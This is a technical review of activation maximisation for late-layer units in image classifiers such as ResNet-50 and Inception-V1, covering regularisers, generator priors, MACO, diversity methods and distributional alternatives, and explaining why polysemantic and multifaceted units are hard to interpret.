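# Activation maximisation for late-layer units in image classifiers, and why those layers are hard to interpret

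## Classifiers, layers and units

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying trained neural networks. It searches for the input that makes one component of a network, called a unit, as active as possible. In an image classifier the input is an image, and researchers offer the resulting image as an explanation of what the unit responds to. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) credit Erhan and colleagues with introducing the core idea in 2009 and describe much of the later work as an effort to keep noise out of the images.

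Some of these images are easy to read, but others run together parts of several unrelated objects. It is therefore unclear whether a maximising image explains its unit, and whether units in the late layers, meaning the last few before the class scores, represent single features at all. These questions need separate answers. A unit that responds only to dog snouts might still yield an unreadable image, because the search can end in images unlike any photograph. Or the image might show a clear dog snout but leave out the cars that excite the unit almost as much.

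### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. ResNet-50 is a typical example. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained it and several related networks on 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes from the ImageNet collection.

The input is a crop of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer passes 64 small filters over the crop. Each filter multiplies a patch of 7 × 7 pixels by a set of learned weights, sums the products, moves two pixels along and repeats. The result is a grid of 112 × 112 numbers that records how well each patch matches the filter. One such grid is a channel, and a layer that works in this way is convolutional. A rescaling step follows, and then a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces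 every negative number with zero. Next comes max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood and halves the width of the grid again. From there on the grid shrinks and the number of channels grows:

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Positions | Channels or units |
|---|---|---|
| Input crop | 224 × 224 | 3 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Stage 2 (after max pooling) | 56 × 56 | 256 |
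| Stage 3 | 28 × 28 | 512 |
| Stage 4 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |
| Stage 5 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 |
| Average pooling (penultimate layer) | 1 × 1 | 2,048 |
| Linear layer (logits) | none | 1,000 |

Stages 2 to 5 have 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks respectively, and each block has three convolutions. With the first convolution and the final linear layer, that makes 50 layers with weights. A shortcut connection around each block adds the block's input x to the output of its convolutions, F(x), and the block outputs ReLU(F(x) + x). He and colleagues added the shortcuts because very deep networks without them had a higher training error than shallower ones. The shortcuts also affect how single channels can be studied. Except where a new stage begins, the addition goes channel by channel, so channel 300 at the end of a block holds its value from before the block plus a correction.

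Stage 5 leaves 2,048 channels of 7 × 7 positions. Average pooling replaces each channel with the mean of its 49 values, and these 2,048 means form the penultimate layer, the last hidden layer of the network. If hᵢ(p) is the value of channel i at position p, the activation of penultimate unit i is

aᵢ = (1/49) Σₚ hᵢ(p).

The average discards position, so a weak response across the whole image and a strong response in one corner can give the same aᵢ. Because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, aᵢ is never negative.

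A linear layer then computes one score for each class, the logit. For class k it is

zₖ = Σᵢ Wₖᵢ aᵢ + bₖ,

where Wₖᵢ is the weight from penultimate unit i to class k and bₖ is a constant. ResNet-50 has about two million such weights, 2,048 for each of the 1,000 classes. Finally the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

*Feature Visualization* treats the logit as the evidence for a class and the probability as the likelihood of the class given all the evidence. For example, with three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of about 0.67. If the other two logits drop to 0 and −1, that probability rises to about 0.84, although the evidence for the first class has not changed.

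### Units, directions and features

The literature uses the word "unit" in several senses. *Feature Visualization* distinguishes a neuron, which is one channel at one position, from the whole channel. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* applies "unit" to both, and also to entire layers and class scores. It is more helpful to define a unit narrowly, as one neuron of a fully connected layer or one channel of a convolutional layer, usually averaged over positions. In ResNet-50, the average of a channel at the end of stage 5 is exactly a penultimate unit, so maximising one also maximises the other. This is not the case in older networks such as the AlexNet variant studied in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016), which has two fully connected hidden layers of 4,096 units each between the last convolution and the logits. Units in those layers have no grid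 of positions to average.

Much of the work on single units used Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes its 22 layers with weights, most of them in nine modules named 3a to 5b. Each module applies 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters and a pooling path in parallel and stacks the resulting channels. The last module has 1,024 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. Average pooling reduces them to 1,024 penultimate units, and a linear layer and a softmax follow, as in ResNet-50. Researchers name a unit by module and channel, so 4e:55 is channel 55 of the 832 in module 4e, two modules before the final pooling. Part of the network's appeal is that it is small enough for a group of people to go through its neurons one at a time. Distill, an online journal that ran a series of articles on the network, counts around 10,000 distinct neurons,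 treating each channel as one neuron across all positions.

Deeper units can be affected by more of the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the receptive field as the size of the input region that produces a given output. In ResNet-50 the first convolution has a receptive field 7 pixels wide. Max pooling then combines three neighbouring values along each side, spaced two pixels apart, which widens the field to 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels. By the last convolutional stage it is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the crop, so each of the 49 positions can in principle depend on the whole image. However, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that pixels near the centre have more influence, following a Gaussian curve, and that the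 effective field occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one. According to *Learned Features*, the first convolutional layers respond to edges and simple textures, later ones to more complex textures and patterns, and the last ones to objects or their parts. A late unit can therefore depend on combinations of object, part and background that are too large to fit in an 11-pixel patch.

For any one photograph, the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 produces a list of 2,048 numbers. That list is a point in a space with 2,048 axes, one for each unit, and photographs that give similar activations lie close together in it. To ask what unit 300 detects is to ask which images lie far out along axis 300, whatever their other 2,047 coordinates. But there is no need to measure along an axis. A direction is any weighted combination of the units in a layer,

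v · a = Σᵢ vᵢ aᵢ,

and a single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

An invented layer with two units shows why the choice matters. Every photograph of a cat gives the activations (3, 3), every photograph of a car gives (3, 0), and everything else gives (0, 0). Unit 1 is equally active for cats and cars, so its maximising image might well contain both. But unit 1 minus unit 2 is 3 for every car and 0 for everything else. The final linear layer computes such weighted sums, so the mixture in unit 1 doesn't hinder the classifier, only a person who inspects that unit alone.

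A unit or a direction may carry a feature, but definitions of "feature" vary. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay based mostly on examples from Inception-V1, defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, which makes every unit a feature. It reserves "meaningful feature" for one that responds to a property people can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, requires a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. Asking whether a unit carries one feature or several requires a definition that distinguishes features from units. The most useful definition is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not any one unit carries it.

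Olah and colleagues report that some researchers take meaningful units almost for granted, while others doubt that networks represent many such properties beyond the simplest and suspect that they rely mainly on texture, local structure or patterns that humans cannot perceive. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, Olah and colleagues believe that the typical neuron is understandable or, if it is not, that some other direction is. This is their judgement rather than a measurement, and it rests largely on one network.

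### Units that respond to more than one thing

Each logit has a label. Training raises the "grocery store" logit on photographs with that label, so anyone who maximises it knows in advance roughly what the image should show, and can notice when it shows something else. However, the label gives only the intended meaning. Nguyen and colleagues point out that many training photographs of grocery stores show rows of apples or artichokes, and when they made images to excite the grocery store logit, their network ranked "custard apple" or "fig" first for some of these images.

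A penultimate unit, such as channel 300, has no such standard because nobody labels it. Training shapes it only through its 1,000 outgoing weights, one to each class, so it can learn any pattern of response that lowers the overall error. If its maximising image shows a strange mixture, there is no label to help determine whether the mixture reflects what the unit responds to or is a product of the search.

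A unit that responds to a mixture of images is multifaceted if they show visually different forms of one concept, and polysemantic if they show unrelated features. The grocery store logit is multifaceted because it has to respond to both produce and storefronts, and a unit for bell peppers of every colour would be too. The standard example of a polysemantic unit is 4e:55 in Inception-V1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues count polysemantic units as a special case of multifaceted ones, but the distinction is useful because only the other multifaceted units can be described by a single name, even though each needs several pictures.

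The line between them depends on a judgement about which things are related, and people may reasonably disagree about borderline cases. Barez and colleagues give a stricter definition of polysemantic neurons, written for language models. It requires that a neuron respond strongly to two distinct concepts and that changing its activation affect behaviour associated with both. A gallery of images that excite a unit cannot show that effect on behaviour.

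Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer as a whole represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of a language model, states that a layer of dimension n may linearly represent many more than n features. A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for at most 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in toy networks. They regard these as proxies for the superposition they "suspect might exist" in real networks, and Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses. If it occurs in the late layers of classifiers, polysemantic units should be common there. Such units could also arise without superposition. In the invented layer with cats and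 cars, unit 1 mixes features even though there are only as many features as units.

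## How activation maximisation makes an image

### The objective and the ascent

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights while the training images stay the same. In activation maximisation the weights stay fixed and the pixels of a single image change. The aim is to find

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)],

where x is the image, a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, R(x) is a penalty on images of some unwanted kind, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

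The target can be anything that has a gradient with respect to the pixels, not just one unit. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) uses the logits of networks that classify tissue samples, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the summed activations of several neurons, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the similarity between a layer's activations and a chosen direction.

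Activation maximisation needs some limit on x. Consider a unit with two inputs and weights 3 and 4, so that a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. The input (10, 10) gives 70 and (100, 100) gives 700, so there is no maximum. Now restrict x to a length of at most 1, where length is the square root of the sum of squares. The input (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives 4, but the best choice is (0.6, 0.8), which gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. This is the weight vector (3, 4) shrunk to length 1. The same holds for every linear unit, because w · x is never larger than the length of w times the length of x, and equals it only when x points the same way as w. Penalising squared length instead gives an input in the same direction. The maximiser of 3x₁ + 4x₂ − λ(x₁² + x₂²) is (3, 4)/(2λ), which is (0.6, 0.8) when λ = 2.5.

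Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, used the first kind of limit and held the length of x constant. They pointed out that for a unit in the first layer the maximising input is proportional to the unit's own filter, so no search is needed. For deeper units there is no such formula, and they used gradient ascent:

1. Start from an image, usually random noise.
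2. Run the network on it to get a(x).
3. Use backpropagation to find the gradient, which gives for every pixel value the rate at which a(x) − λR(x) would change if that value rose slightly.
4. Move all the pixel values a small step ε along the gradient: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε∇[a(xₜ) − λR(xₜ)].
5. Repeat until the activation stops rising or a fixed number of steps has passed.

For the unit with weights (3, 4), starting at (1, 0) with ε = 0.1 and rescaling to length 1 after each step raises the activation from 3 to 4.04, 4.56 and 4.80 over three steps. The gradient of this unit is (3, 4) everywhere, but in a deep network the gradient changes with the image, so the ascent can guarantee only a local maximum, an image whose activation no small change would raise.

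Erhan and colleagues used small networks trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 pixel patches of photographs. They ran the ascent from nine random starts per unit and expected the results to differ, since a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the pixels. But most starts led to roughly the same pattern with a similar activation. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or these units tend to have one dominant peak.

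### Logits or probabilities

Four years later, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to a classifier trained on ImageNet. As far as they knew, they were the first to do so. They maximised the logit of a class minus λ times the squared length of the image. Most later work on classes has also used the logit.

The reason, as the earlier example with three classes showed, is that a probability can rise without any more evidence for the class. Now take two classes with logits (2, 2), so that each has a probability of 0.5. Raising the first logit to 4 gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Lowering the second logit to 0 gives exactly the same result. An image that maximises the probability of "goldfish" may therefore contain little of a goldfish and a great deal that counts against other classes. The gradient makes the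 same point. With two classes it is

∇p₁ = p₁p₂(∇z₁ − ∇z₂),

so a step that lowers the rival logit is worth as much as one that raises the target. Simonyan and colleagues did try probabilities, and found the images less clear.

The formula also suggests another explanation. The factor p₁p₂ is close to zero whenever either probability is, so the ascent has almost no gradient to follow. *Feature Visualization* mentions the possibility that the softmax is hard to optimise through, but leaves the question open. It reports no improvement from a reformulation that is usually easier to optimise, which is some evidence against this explanation.

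The softmax can also be a useful objective. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the method, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) note that an image made for the "hartebeest" logit is likely to excite "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike. Maximising the softmax is a better way to find what distinguishes hartebeest from impala, and they suggest applying a softmax across a hidden layer for the same purpose. The resulting image shows what excites a unit more than its neighbours, so for a penultimate-layer unit that shares features with many others, it could leave out most of what the unit responds to.

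### Why plain ascent gives noise

Without a penalty or other restriction, the ascent produces an image that strongly activates the unit but is unrecognisable to people. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly excites the "bell pepper" logit and that the network classifies as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like coloured static.

Part of the explanation is the number of pixels. An input crop for ResNet-50 has 150,528 values. Suppose, for illustration, that these values run from 0 to 1 and that the gradient for each has magnitude 0.001. Changing every value by 0.01 in the helpful direction, which is barely visible, adds about 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5 to the activation. Painting an obvious object into a 10 × 10 patch by changing its 300 values by 0.5 each adds only 0.15. In general, many tiny changes that each follow the gradient can outweigh one visible object. Adversarial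 examples, which are photographs altered almost invisibly so that a network misclassifies them, rely on the same sensitivity.

This explains why small changes add up, but not why they look like static. *Feature Visualization* traces part of that to convolutions and pooling steps that skip pixels. When backpropagation passes through such a step, some pixels receive more gradient than their neighbours, which produces a chequerboard pattern. The paper acknowledges that its explanation is incomplete. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, meaning brightness and colour that change slowly across the image. Nothing in the ascent favours such images unless someone builds that preference in.

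### Smoothness, random movement and frequency

Most later work on activation maximisation has explored ways of restricting the search. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), by Yosinski and colleagues, combined several new penalties and produced clearer images at every layer. In 2016, Nguyen and others began searching among the outputs of an image generator. *Feature Visualization* (2017) combined random movements of the image with a change of coordinates, which became the standard method. Each of these restrictions makes some images easier to reach than others, so each affects the result differently.

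The simplest regulariser penalises total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels across the image. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, and a row with 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, so the penalty discourages the rapid alternation typical of noise. But the second row is a clean edge, and it is still penalised more than a flat grey row, which has a total variation of 0. The images therefore lose real edges and fine texture along with the noise. Blurring the image slightly after every step has much the same effect. A bilateral filter, which blurs within regions but less across sharp boundaries, preserves edges somewhat better.

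With random movement, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step, so the ascent in effect maximises the average activation over many slightly moved copies. Noise that depends on the exact alignment of pixels with filters loses its effect after a shift of one pixel, but a dog's snout still activates the unit. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps. This favours patterns that tolerate such movement, so the image would understate any dependence the unit has on an exact position or angle.

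The change of coordinates needs slightly more explanation. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, from slow ones that span the whole picture to fast ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Instead of adjusting pixels, the program adjusts the coefficient z of each wave, after multiplying it by a scale w that is large for slow waves and small for fast ones:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse transform and ⊙ multiplies element by element. A gradient step in z then moves each wave in the image by w² times as much as a step in pixels would. If a slow wave has w = 1 and a fast one has w = 0.1, the fast one grows a hundred times more slowly. The recipe also removes the correlations between the colour channels, which it measures on the training set.

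Unlike a penalty, this rescaling does not change which images are maxima. It changes the path of the ascent, and therefore which local maximum the ascent reaches and how much noise has built up by the time it stops. *Feature Visualization* could not settle whether the rescaling only speeds up the search or also acts as a hidden preference for smooth images. It reports that the ascent was still improving after very many steps, which suggests that the ascent was slow and had not converged.

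All three devices remain in use. *SALVE* (2025), for example, combines a penalty on large pixel values, total variation and random transformations.

### Borrowing from real images

A stronger restriction is to search only among images that a second network can produce. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator G that turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Its developers trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of a classifier, and also to fool another network whose task was to tell its pictures from real ones. The ascent then adjusts the code:

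h* = argmaxₕ [a(G(h)) − R(h)].

Changing one number in h alters many pixels together, in ways that tend to keep the picture realistic. The images have natural colours and whole objects, but it is hard to tell which parts of them activate the unit. If a unit responds only to a patch of orange fur, a generator trained on photographs may add the rest of the fox.

Recent versions use diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) steers a diffusion model with text prompts to produce images for penultimate-layer units as well as classes. It scores 0.94 on an automatic measure of image quality, against 0.37 for the 2015 method of Yosinski and colleagues. This kind of measure gives higher scores to attractive pictures, and a diffusion model produces attractive pictures whatever the unit responds to, so the higher score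 is weak evidence of a better explanation.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, wanted to make natural-looking images without a generator. To show where the standard Fourier recipe fails, they first used it to maximise each ImageNet logit of a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and lets each patch draw on all the others in every layer. On average, the images had far more energy in high frequencies than photographs do. They did not see this in older convolutional networks such as VGG, and they suggest that the recipe's boost to low frequencies stops working when a network is too deep.

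Their remedy, MACO, splits each wave's coefficient into a magnitude r, which is the strength of the wave, and a phase φ, which is the position of its crests:

z = r e^{iφ}.

MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images and adjusts only the phases, because in experiments people recognised objects mainly by phase. An edge appears where the crests of many waves line up. With the magnitudes fixed, the ascent can no longer concentrate energy in high frequencies. MACO has no λ to tune and half as many numbers to optimise. It also replaces the dozen or so random operations of the earlier recipe with two, adding noise and taking crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. A run takes 256 steps.

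The constraint prevents MACO from producing an evenly coloured image, which has no waves beyond its average colour, even for a unit that responds best to clear blue sky. Every MACO image must contain the required texture somewhere. Fel and colleagues partly address this by fading out the regions where the gradient was small during the ascent. They also concede that an informative image, such as one that reveals a spurious feature, may have to depart from the natural spectrum. A variant in *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a particular photograph and keeps that photograph's magnitudes.

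Restrictions also lower the activation that images reach, as Fel and colleagues measured on a transformer called FlexiViT. MACO images reached an average logit of 5.1 with the crops and the noise, 8.2 without the crops, and 11.7 without either, but the less restricted images looked less like photographs of the class. The standard Fourier recipe showed the same trade-off, reaching 3.2 with its transformations and 12.4 without them. Published images are therefore far from the strongest stimuli the ascent can find.

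How well MACO works is less clear than the first results suggested. Fel and colleagues made images for 500 logits of ResNet50V2, a revised ResNet-50, and tested them on six other classifiers. These assigned 82 to 97 per cent of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 20 to 64 per cent of the standard Fourier images. But *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) found that the original ResNet-50 classified only 29 per cent of the MACO images made for its own logits as intended, and 21 per cent of the Fourier images. The two groups used different versions of the network, and Görgün and colleagues made smaller images, of 224 pixels. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the settings matter about as much as the choice of method.

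Görgün and colleagues then dropped maximisation itself. They collect real images that excite the target, record the spread of values in each channel of several layers, and adjust a new image until its channels have the same spread. This discourages endless repetition, since a real photograph rarely fills a channel with high values. For hidden units, they weight each channel by its relevance to the target, to keep out background that merely tends to accompany it. ResNet-50 recognised 99.9 per cent of these images, and an independent model, CLIP, recognised 67 per cent, close to its 69 per cent for photographs. For a logit, however, the reference images are photographs of the class. A recognisable image of that class therefore comes partly from the references, so recognition is weaker evidence of what the network has learned.

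### What is different about late layers

For a first-layer filter in ResNet-50 at one position, the search covers 147 numbers (7 × 7 pixels in three colour channels), and the answer is known in advance. A late unit can depend on the whole 224 × 224 crop, so the search covers 150,528 numbers, and nothing restricts it to the region where an object would be.

Nguyen and colleagues observe that images made for the bell pepper logit often contain several scattered pieces of pepper. They leave open whether the network has learned only local signs of a pepper, such as shiny green skin, or whether changing pixels one by one makes it much easier to add another fragment than to assemble a whole pepper.

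The choice of target can encourage such repetition. In a convolutional layer, one can maximise a channel at a single position or its average over all positions. Suppose one snout raises a channel in ResNet-50's last stage to 10 at one of its 49 positions and leaves the others at zero. The average is then 10/49, or about 0.2. Snouts at every position would raise it to 10, so maximising the average favours filling the image with copies. Maximising a single position tends to produce one pattern near the centre of that position's field. The average matches what the classifier uses, because each penultimate unit is a channel's average and the logits depend only on these averages. A single position may give a clearer picture of the part that the channel detects. Most images in *Feature Visualization* come from whole channels.

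The gradient also has further to travel. By the chain rule it is a product of one matrix of derivatives per layer,

∇a(x) = J₁ᵀJ₂ᵀ ⋯ J_Lᵀ e,

where Jₗ holds the derivatives of layer l's outputs with respect to its inputs and e picks out the unit. Errors and irregularities can build up along this product. ResNet-50 halves the resolution five times between the input crop and its final 7 × 7 grid, and each halving can add its own chequerboard to the gradient. Shortcut connections help, because the derivative of F(x) + x is the derivative of F plus the identity, which leaves a direct path around each block. There is also a practical trap. A ReLU passes no gradient where its input is negative, so if the starting noise leaves a channel at zero in all 49 positions, the ascent cannot begin. Erhan and colleagues avoided the difficulty in their own networks by maximising the sum that enters the unit,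 before the nonlinearity.

It is uncertain how much the longer path matters by itself. Fel and colleagues say it is common knowledge that deeper models need more and larger random transformations. But this is a comparison between networks that differ in design as well as depth, so it does not show that the search gets steadily worse from layer to layer within a single network.

Finally, many different images may excite a late unit almost equally. Training favours last layers that are insensitive to pose, lighting and background, so a unit for dogs should respond both to a close-up of a face and to a dog seen from the side. Researchers have found units with several such facets. The ascent returns one image, and repeating it from new random noise helps little because different starts often lead to similar results, as Erhan and colleagues found in small networks and Nguyen and colleagues report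 more generally. The similarity may mean only that one kind of image is the easiest to reach from noise, not that the unit responds to just one kind.

### Asking for several images

One way to look for the others is to make several images at once and reward them for being different. *Feature Visualization* does this with a measure borrowed from research on artistic style. For each image b, the program takes a layer of the network and computes a table of how strongly its channels respond together. The entry for channels i and j is

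Gᵇᵢⱼ = Σₚ hᵢ(p) hⱼ(p),

summed over positions p. It then compares the tables of every pair of images by the cosine of the angle between them and adds up the results with a minus sign:

C = − Σ_b Σ_{c≠b} (Gᵇ · Gᶜ) / (‖Gᵇ‖ ‖Gᶜ‖).

The ascent maximises the sum of the activations plus a multiple of C. The cosine is 1, the worst case, when two images excite the same channels in the same proportions, and 0 when they excite entirely separate channels. Because the sum runs over positions, moving an object to another corner does not count as a difference, so the term favours new textures and parts but not new layouts.

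In one example, the single image for a unit in module 4a of Inception-V1 seems to show the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. Some of the diverse images for the same unit have no eyes, but they share the texture of fur. Photographs supported the interpretation that the unit responds to this texture, and one of them showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

The method has no natural setting for how different the images should be. If C has too little weight, the images are near copies, and if it has too much, the ascent adds unrelated details, such as stray eyes, to make them differ. The method may also mix features of footballs and tennis balls in each image when a person would want one picture of each. Nguyen and colleagues list several alternatives. One is to sort the training images into clusters and start the ascent from the average of each. Another is to maximise two units together,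 so that pairing "bird" with "apron" gives a different bird from pairing it with "candles". Both require choosing the clusters or the companion unit beforehand, and none of these methods can guarantee that it has found every kind of image that excites the unit.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

Most of these techniques were developed on convolutional networks. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied one procedure to three convolutional networks, MobileNet (about 4 million weights), InceptionV3 (about 24 million) and ResNet50V2 (about 26 million), and to a vision transformer, ViT-B/16 (86 million). For each network, they started from random Fourier coefficients, applied random shifts, scalings and rotations, and ran 1,000 steps of gradient ascent. A transformer has no channels in the convolutional sense, so they took one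 of the numbers each layer computes for every patch and combined its values across patches, much as one averages a channel over positions.

They looked first at the logits, which they call the penultimate layer. All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug", orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly" and yellow-green clusters for "pineapple". MobileNet tended to repeat small motifs, ResNet50V2 produced sharply separated forms, and the transformer's images were diffuse, without clear outlines. In MobileNet, the first layers produced edges and fine textures, the next layers produced honeycombs, grids and spirals, and layers 9 to 12 produced fur, eyes and shapes like flowers or faces. For the transformer, they describe only layers 1 to 5, where the images changed from dots and stripes to more complex arrangements covering the whole image.

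Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that larger models tend to produce more abstract features, which are harder to turn into readable images, particularly in deeper layers. The evidence is thin. They offer only pictures and descriptions, with no scores or judgements from other people. The largest of the four models is also the only transformer, so the effects of size and design cannot be separated. The diffuse images may also come from the procedure, since Fel and colleagues had found that Fourier ascent on a transformer puts too much energy into high frequencies.

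Zhu and Cangelosi say that working with Fourier coefficients suppresses high-frequency noise by itself, but their published algorithm contains no scale w. Without one, the Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, so a plain gradient step on the coefficients changes the image in the same way as a step on the pixels, up to a constant factor in size. If their program follows the algorithm as printed, the smoother images must come from the random movements.

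The same paper uses the ascent to make the networks misclassify photographs. The program starts from a photograph and raises the logit of a wrong class for 30 steps. It penalises roughness in the change and limits how far each pixel value can move, to 0.01 for ResNet50V2 and 0.05 for the transformer on a scale from 0 to 1. In the examples shown, the network classifies a ladybug as a monarch butterfly, although the photograph looks almost the same to a person. As in the readable images, a(x) is a logit, and the result differs because of the starting point and the restrictions.

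### A distribution in place of a maximum

A single best image may be the wrong thing to look for, however good the restrictions. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, begin from the fact that maximising a(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

exp(a(x) − λR(x)).

Seen this way, the penalty is an assumption about which images are natural, with a smaller R(x) meaning a more likely image. Under a total variation penalty, for example, a blank image counts as the most natural because its total variation is zero.

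Even with a perfect model of natural images, the most probable image could be unlike nearly all the others. For example, if each of an image's 150,528 values is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable image is zero everywhere and has a length of 0. But almost every image drawn this way has a length near √150,528, or about 388. Zhou and colleagues argue that a maximising image can be atypical in the same way.

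They propose to describe a feature by how it changes the distribution of natural images. Let p(x) be that distribution. Among all distributions q whose average activation reaches a chosen level m, they take the one closest to p, where the measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))].

The solution is a reweighted version of p:

q(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z,

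where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and β depends on m. A larger β gives more weight to strong activations.

Suppose that 1 per cent of natural images show cats and give a unit an activation of 5, that 1 per cent show cars and give 4, and that the rest give 0. A search for the maximum finds a cat and misses the cars. With β = 1, the new distribution consists of 49 per cent cats, 18 per cent cars and 33 per cent other images, so a few samples would probably show both cats and cars. With β = 2, it has 88 per cent cats and 12 per cent cars, and as β grows further, the share of cats approaches 100 per cent. For a late unit that responds to a mixture of things, sampling can therefore show more of the mixture than a single image does, but how much it shows depends on the choice of β.

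Zhou and colleagues draw samples using a diffusion model as a stand-in for p. At each denoising step, the program estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the activation for that estimate, and moves the image slightly in that direction. They call this method EnergyDPS. Unlike *DEXTER*, it doesn't use text prompts. Such prompts could exclude features that have no name.

They tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a vision model that doesn't sort images into a fixed list of classes. They targeted features from a transcoder instead of units. A transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder, a model trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. For 100 randomly chosen features, they tuned EnergyDPS and MACO to reach similar average activations, 16.2 and 16.5. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on one automatic measure of image quality, and MACO scored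 0.42. Four people who did not know which method had made each image rated the images' clarity from 1 to 4, giving EnergyDPS an average of 2.9 and MACO 1.9.

These results are promising, but they address a different problem. The transcoder is meant to separate features that single units mix, so the test leaves out the mixed units for which a distribution would be most useful. As with earlier generators, the samples are also limited by the model that produces them, and can be no more varied or accurate than the diffusion model's representation of natural images. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss evidence that the classifier uses but that looks unnatural, and that it is slower and needs more memory than gradient ascent on a single image.

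## What inspection of single late-layer units has found

To interpret a unit, researchers usually compare its maximising images with its dataset examples, the photographs that activate it most, and look for what they have in common. In late layers they have found multifaceted units, polysemantic units, and concepts that many units represent together. Discussions of hard-to-interpret units often conflate these findings because any of them could explain a confusing image.

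### One concept with several appearances

The clearest examples come from multifaceted feature visualisation, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2016 and tested on their AlexNet variant. Instead of starting each ascent from random noise, they started from blurred photographs:

1. Collect images. For a class logit these are the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class. For a hidden unit they are the 1,000 photographs, out of 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, that excite the unit most.
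2. Run the network on each image and record the activations of a layer. For class logits this is the penultimate layer, which gives 4,096 numbers per image.
3. Reduce the 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images differ most, and then to two with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar images close together.
4. Divide the resulting map into clusters, usually ten.
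5. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel, and start an ascent from each average.

The average image keeps little more than a layout of colours, such as blue above green, and gradient ascent fills in the details. Averages of 15 images worked better than single images or averages of 50, 100 or 200.

Activation maximisation produced clearly different images for the same class logit, though a single name covers all the images for each logit. The "movie theater" logit gave rows of seats facing a stage, but also the front of the building at night. "Pool table" gave close-ups of balls on green felt and whole tables in dark rooms, and "bow tie" gave ties on a white background, on people and on cats.

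Nguyen and colleagues also started the ascent from blends of two photographs from different clusters, to test whether these appearances have separate peaks. With ostriches, the ascent usually produced either large heads against the sky or distant birds on a plain, and rarely a hybrid. With peppers, however, it turned a stuffed or cut-open pepper into a whole one. The network may never have associated stuffing with the class, or whole peppers may be so common in training that the ascent moves towards them from almost any starting image. The absence of an appearance from the results is therefore poor evidence that the unit does not respond to it.

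The results for logits also depend heavily on the photographs. The clusters come from images already labelled with the class, so they would show the variety of ImageNet's theatres even if the logit responded to only some of them. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how to find the true number of appearances. *Feature Visualization* describes their approach as having limited success. Using its own diversity term, it found that unit 9 in module 5a of Inception-V1 responds to several kinds of ball.

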